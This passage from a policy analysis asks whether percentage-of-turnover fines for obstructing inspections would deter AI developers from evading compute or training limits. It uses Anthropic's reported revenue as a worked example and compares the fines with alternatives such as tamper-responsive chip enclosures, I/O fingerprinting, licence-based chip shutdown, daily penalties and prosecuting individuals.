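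### What 1% would mean for Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful test case because it published its accounts for a planned share sale. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Multiplying these figures by four gives yearly rates of $68 billion and $5.6 billion.

Annualising one quarter overstates 2026 sales, because sales were much lower in the earlier quarters. *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion.

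| Turnover used | Amount | Fine at 0.15%, IFF's rate | Fine at 1% | Fine at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, times four | $5.6 billion | $8 million | $56 million | $168 million |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third | $50 billion | $75 million | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | $102 million | $680 million | $2.04 billion |

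#### The ceiling lags behind a growing company

The maximum fine under Regulation 1/2003 depends on turnover in the business year before the decision. In December 2026, a regulator applying the same rule to Anthropic would have to use the company's 2025 sales. If those were roughly $5.6 billion, the maximum would be $56 million, or 0.08% of the company's current yearly rate of sales. In January 2027, the regulator would use 2026 sales instead, and the maximum would rise about ninefold to $500 million.

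The lag is made less serious by the fact that the turnover that counts is from the year before the decision, not the year before the breach. IFF's employee deleted his messages in March 2023, and the Commission based the fine on turnover for the whole of that year. A developer that is still growing should expect a higher ceiling by the time a regulator reaches a decision. But if inspectors wanted to penalise a developer while a prohibited training run was still going on, they would have to use the old, low figure. A simple correction would be to use turnover from the latest four quarters, or from the preceding year if that is higher.

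#### Is a lead worth more than the fine?

A $680 million fine would cost Anthropic a little over three weeks' profit, based on the 15% adjusted operating margin that Nolan reports for the third quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and certain charitable charges. No board would accept such a loss through an oversight like failing to brief the IT department.

The fine seems less likely to deter deliberate evasion. Anthropic could pay $680 million with less than half a percent of the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and would hardly have done so unless it expected advanced models to earn far more than the fine.

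The exact value of a lead over rivals is unknown, but leads appear to be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a one-month delay would use up a sixth of the lead.

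A hypothetical developer with Anthropic's current yearly rate of sales would lose a tenth of a year's sales, or $6.8 billion, if complying with a limit delayed its next model. At a 15% profit margin, it would lose about $1 billion in profit. If evading the limit carried a 50% chance of a fine, the expected fine would be $340 million at the 1% ceiling and $51 million at IFF's rate, so the developer would lose less by evading in both cases. At the AI Act's 3% ceiling, the expected fine would be about $1 billion, roughly the same as the profit lost by complying.

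The result depends heavily on the margin. Much of a developer's spending on research and computing stays the same when it loses customers, so the lost sales might reduce its profit by far more than 15% of their value. If they reduced it by 50% of their value, the fine would have to reach 10% of turnover, the EU's ceiling for cartel fines, to cancel the gain. A lower chance of detection would raise the necessary fine further. But a developer caught cheating might also lose customers and staff, which would add to the penalty.

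Some writers conclude from similar arithmetic that the chance of detection matters more than the size of the fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example based on Indian penalties for poor data security. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a fine and damage to its reputation would cost 3.5 billion. The company complies if the chance that a breach happens and is detected is above 2.9%. The conclusion makes sense when compliance costs much less than the penalty. But for an AI developer that might lose its lead by complying, compliance could cost more than the maximum fine, and then even certain detection would not deter evasion.

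#### Laboratories without sales and state projects

A cap on fines based only on turnover would be close to zero for a start-up that had billions of dollars from investors but no sales. The same would be true of a research subsidiary funded by a wealthy parent company, unless the law counts the whole group as one undertaking.

Fines tied to turnover are even harder to apply to a state project. A military laboratory has a budget instead of sales. A government that had approved the project would be unlikely to punish it for keeping inspectors out, and a fine would only move money from one public account to another. Another country's regulator would probably have no way to collect.

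### Hidden sites, foreign companies and irreversible harm

Even a large fine comes too late to recover a stolen model or undo a catastrophe that a model has caused, and a company that has gained a decisive advantage may not care about the fine. The best reply is that an obstruction fine punishes an earlier step. If inspectors find an altered log before a dangerous training run is complete, they still have time to stop the run.

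Penalties would have to come much faster than the Commission usually imposes them. The E.ON decision took twenty months. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would fall to about a sixth in twenty months, so a run that needed a large data centre when inspectors found a broken seal might need a much smaller one by the time the developer was fined.

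Obstruction fines also depend on inspectors knowing where to go. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites and other methods can mostly detect unconcealed data centres with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach their proposed training limit. If a larger cluster were equally efficient, 10,000 would need little more than a day.

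Better chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers could help find these sites. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers using public sources had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, and suggests that much of the remainder is traceable too. A fine for failing to report chips might encourage honest owners to declare them, but an owner already running a secret site would mostly worry about being found.

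Some companies will be beyond the regulator's reach. The United States can impose civil penalties on foreign resellers of its chips, but Avellar and Grunewald consider tracking chips through foreign companies impractical without formal cooperation from those companies' governments. A regulator can put pressure on a foreign developer that wants to sell in its market or buy chips from its suppliers, but it has much less influence over other foreign developers.

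A further problem is that treaties bind states, while fines tied to turnover apply to companies. A treaty could require each government to fine developers that obstruct inspectors, which would work reasonably well if a company was evading the rules against its government's wishes. If the government was helping the company, other countries would need a way to punish the state.

### What verification proposals say about penalties

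Researchers have written a lot about detecting violations of an AI agreement and rather little about what should happen to someone who refuses to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of detection methods, excludes enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the policies in eight proposals, but they acknowledge that their own analysis does not specify the response to a detected violation or what would make that response a deterrent.

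*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a type of agreement in which states would use special hardware to show that they were keeping to shared rules, but the hardware would not enforce those rules. In the paper's account, a state that stopped providing proof could expect the others to retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. This threat could work against a state that values the agreement, but other states might hesitate to carry it out over one missing log, because retaliation would leave everyone less safe.

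Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US export control agency pick chips at random by serial number and ask their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or did not arrive, the agency would investigate further or inspect the site. They say their methods are designed to detect violations, not to enforce compliance on their own. A legislature could attach a fine to a missed deadline, which would be simple to prove, but the law would need an exception for chips lost by a courier.

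The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a special inspection. If the treaty's governing council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

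The draft requires each state to set proportionate penalties for individuals and organisations, sufficient to deter prohibited research, but it does not specify an amount or mention turnover. A government could meet this requirement by fining companies a percentage of turnover, but it would have to show that the fine was large enough. Judging by the Anthropic figures, 1% would probably be hard to defend.

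The draft has a gap between these two levels. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it could order a special inspection only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory without technically refusing one. A fine for obstruction would not help then, because no inspection would have begun.

### Seals on AI hardware

Inspectors already use physical seals on a large scale outside competition law. Scher and colleagues quote figures of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities.

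Researchers have proposed building the seal into the computing equipment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a secure enclosure around an AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. This should discourage a developer that wants to cheat in secret, because the developer could not open many enclosures without being noticed. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the chip before an intruder can get around the checks, and is meant for a developer that no longer cares about being caught.

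*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that would detect tampering and respond by wiping secret information from both processors, including the key that the chip uses to sign statements about its work. The chip could then no longer prove that it is complying. The designers could also have the system destroy the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

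This would solve several problems with fines. The penalty would be immediate, would not depend on turnover and would apply equally to a private company and a military laboratory. It would also grow with the number of chips tampered with. But the enclosure would impose the penalty without a hearing, whereas E.ON could dispute the evidence in two courts.

False alarms would therefore matter more than they did with a plastic label. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million. A large developer could afford this but would want compensation, and a developer that had tampered with a few chips could claim a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms among their design goals. A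 cautious regulator might wipe the keys first and destroy chips only after examining them.

The technology is not ready for the largest training runs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the security features built into AI chips do not yet support work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantees would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer began serious work. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be faster, but the enclosures might be easier for an attacker to detach.

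A different approach protects the records instead of the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world to compute a digital fingerprint of everything that passes through. An auditor could later ask for the original data and check it against the fingerprint. If the developer had changed even a small part, the two would not match.

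This would make altered logs much easier to punish, because the regulator would only have to show that the developer had failed to produce matching data, not prove what the missing data contained. The regulator could not tell from the mismatch whether someone had hidden a training run or a disk had failed. But if negligence were enough for a fine, the developer would have a good reason to keep backups.

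### Would other penalties work better?

#### A minimum amount and a different base

A fixed minimum fine would apply even to laboratories with no sales, but no single figure suits both a small start-up and a large laboratory. A fine of €15 million, the lowest ceiling under the AI Act, would worry the start-up but would be a minor expense for a laboratory spending a billion euros on computing. A minimum high enough to deter that laboratory would ruin a small company over a careless mistake.

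Computing spending would be a better base for fines than turnover, because it roughly tracks what a developer can train, and a developer has to spend the money whether or not it sells anything. For an established company, the change might make little difference. Anthropic's total operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, so a fine of 1% of its yearly costs would be about $700 million, compared with $680 million based on revenue.

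The main weakness of basing the maximum fine on computing spending is that a developer hiding a training run would also hide part of that spending, which would lower the maximum. A law could avoid this by using turnover or computing spending, whichever is higher, and by letting the regulator estimate the spending if the developer's records were unreliable.

Unlike turnover, a company's valuation reflects what investors expect it to gain from a lead in AI. But a private company's valuation depends on its last funding round, and share prices can move sharply for reasons unrelated to the breach. Fortune (2026) reports that Super Micro's shares fell about 12% in after-hours trading when the arrest of its co-founder became public. If shares fell like that while the regulator was calculating a fine based on valuation, the fine would shrink. Basing fines on valuation also wouldn't help with state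 projects, which have no shareholders.

#### Daily payments

At the rate in Regulation 1/2003, a company with sales of $68 billion a year would owe up to $9.3 million for each day that it refused to open a data centre. If it kept inspectors out for the 90 days it needed to finish a training run, it would owe up to about $840 million. If the regulator had to use the earlier turnover of $5.6 billion, the total would be only $69 million. A developer might treat either amount as part of the cost of the run.

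The payment could instead double every few days, so that the company could not afford to hold out for three months. That seems reasonable when the request is simple, such as opening a door, and the company can quickly ask a court to suspend the payments. It would be unfair if the company and the inspectors honestly disagreed about what the request covered.

#### Presuming a breach

A regulator could also draw an adverse inference, as in EU subsidy cases, and presume that a developer that withholds evidence has broken the main rule. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a narrow presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the agreed limits is aiming to create superintelligence. Inspectors would still have to prove that the development took place. Presuming that a prohibited training run took place would be a much bigger step, because a developer with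 a damaged log might have done nothing else wrong. That step would be easier to justify if the developer could clear itself another way, such as by rerunning the declared work for the inspectors.

Developers can also game a rule that makes them prove they comply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives an example of a company combining two models, each of which breaks the rules, into a mixture that appears to comply. The paper's mathematical result suggests that a regulator can prevent this by defining failure so that no mixture of failing results counts as a pass. Inspectors who set the tests would need to check that their definition meets this condition before relying on a presumption.

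#### Suspending sales or computing

Suspending a company's business would cost it far more than a fine. Anthropic's revenue was about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so four days of complete suspension would cost it more than a $680 million fine. Blocking one new model would be milder, since customers could keep using the existing ones, and would fit the offence better. But a block on sales would have little effect on a developer that uses its best model only internally, and none on a military laboratory.

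Switching off AI chips would affect all developers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires operators to power down AI hardware if the technical body cannot be confident that the hardware is not being used for prohibited work. Inspectors then check that it stays off. This is more a precaution than a punishment, because it applies even when verification methods are inadequate through no fault of the operator. It still gives the operator a strong reason to cooperate, because nobody can use the chips until the doubt is resolved.

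Petrie and Aarne describe a way to shut down a developer's chips without sending anyone to switch them off. Chips would periodically need a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator, which would issue one only if auditors had seen evidence of compliance. If a developer withheld its logs, its chips would stop working when their licences ran out. Existing chip security is not completely reliable, because an attacker with physical access can sometimes make a chip accept unauthorised code.

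A regulator could do serious damage by wrongly switching off a data centre. Hospitals or banks might depend on its chips, and a government could use a supposed verification problem to favour a domestic company. It would be sensible to limit a suspension to training at first, let a judge review it within days, and reserve it for deliberate refusals or cases where inspectors had lost track of what the chips were doing. A careless mistake that the developer quickly corrected should lead only to a fine.

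#### Holding individuals responsible

Unlike a turnover fine, prosecuting managers can work at laboratories with no sales, if the government is willing to prosecute. Scher and colleagues expect that penalties may need to be severe and cite fines and imprisonment under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. They also suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

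The smuggling case shows that prosecutors can charge a contractor as well as an executive. But the alleged scheme began around 2024, when violating US export law was already punishable by prison, so that penalty did not deter everyone. The people involved may have thought they would not be caught, and dummy servers were a way to reduce the risk of detection.

Prosecution would help more if staff who report evasion were protected. A large hidden training run needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them could expose it. The draft treaty would prohibit retaliation against such people, cancel confidentiality agreements that silenced them, and offer them and their families asylum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also outlines ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state. A fine on the laboratory would be least useful in that situation.
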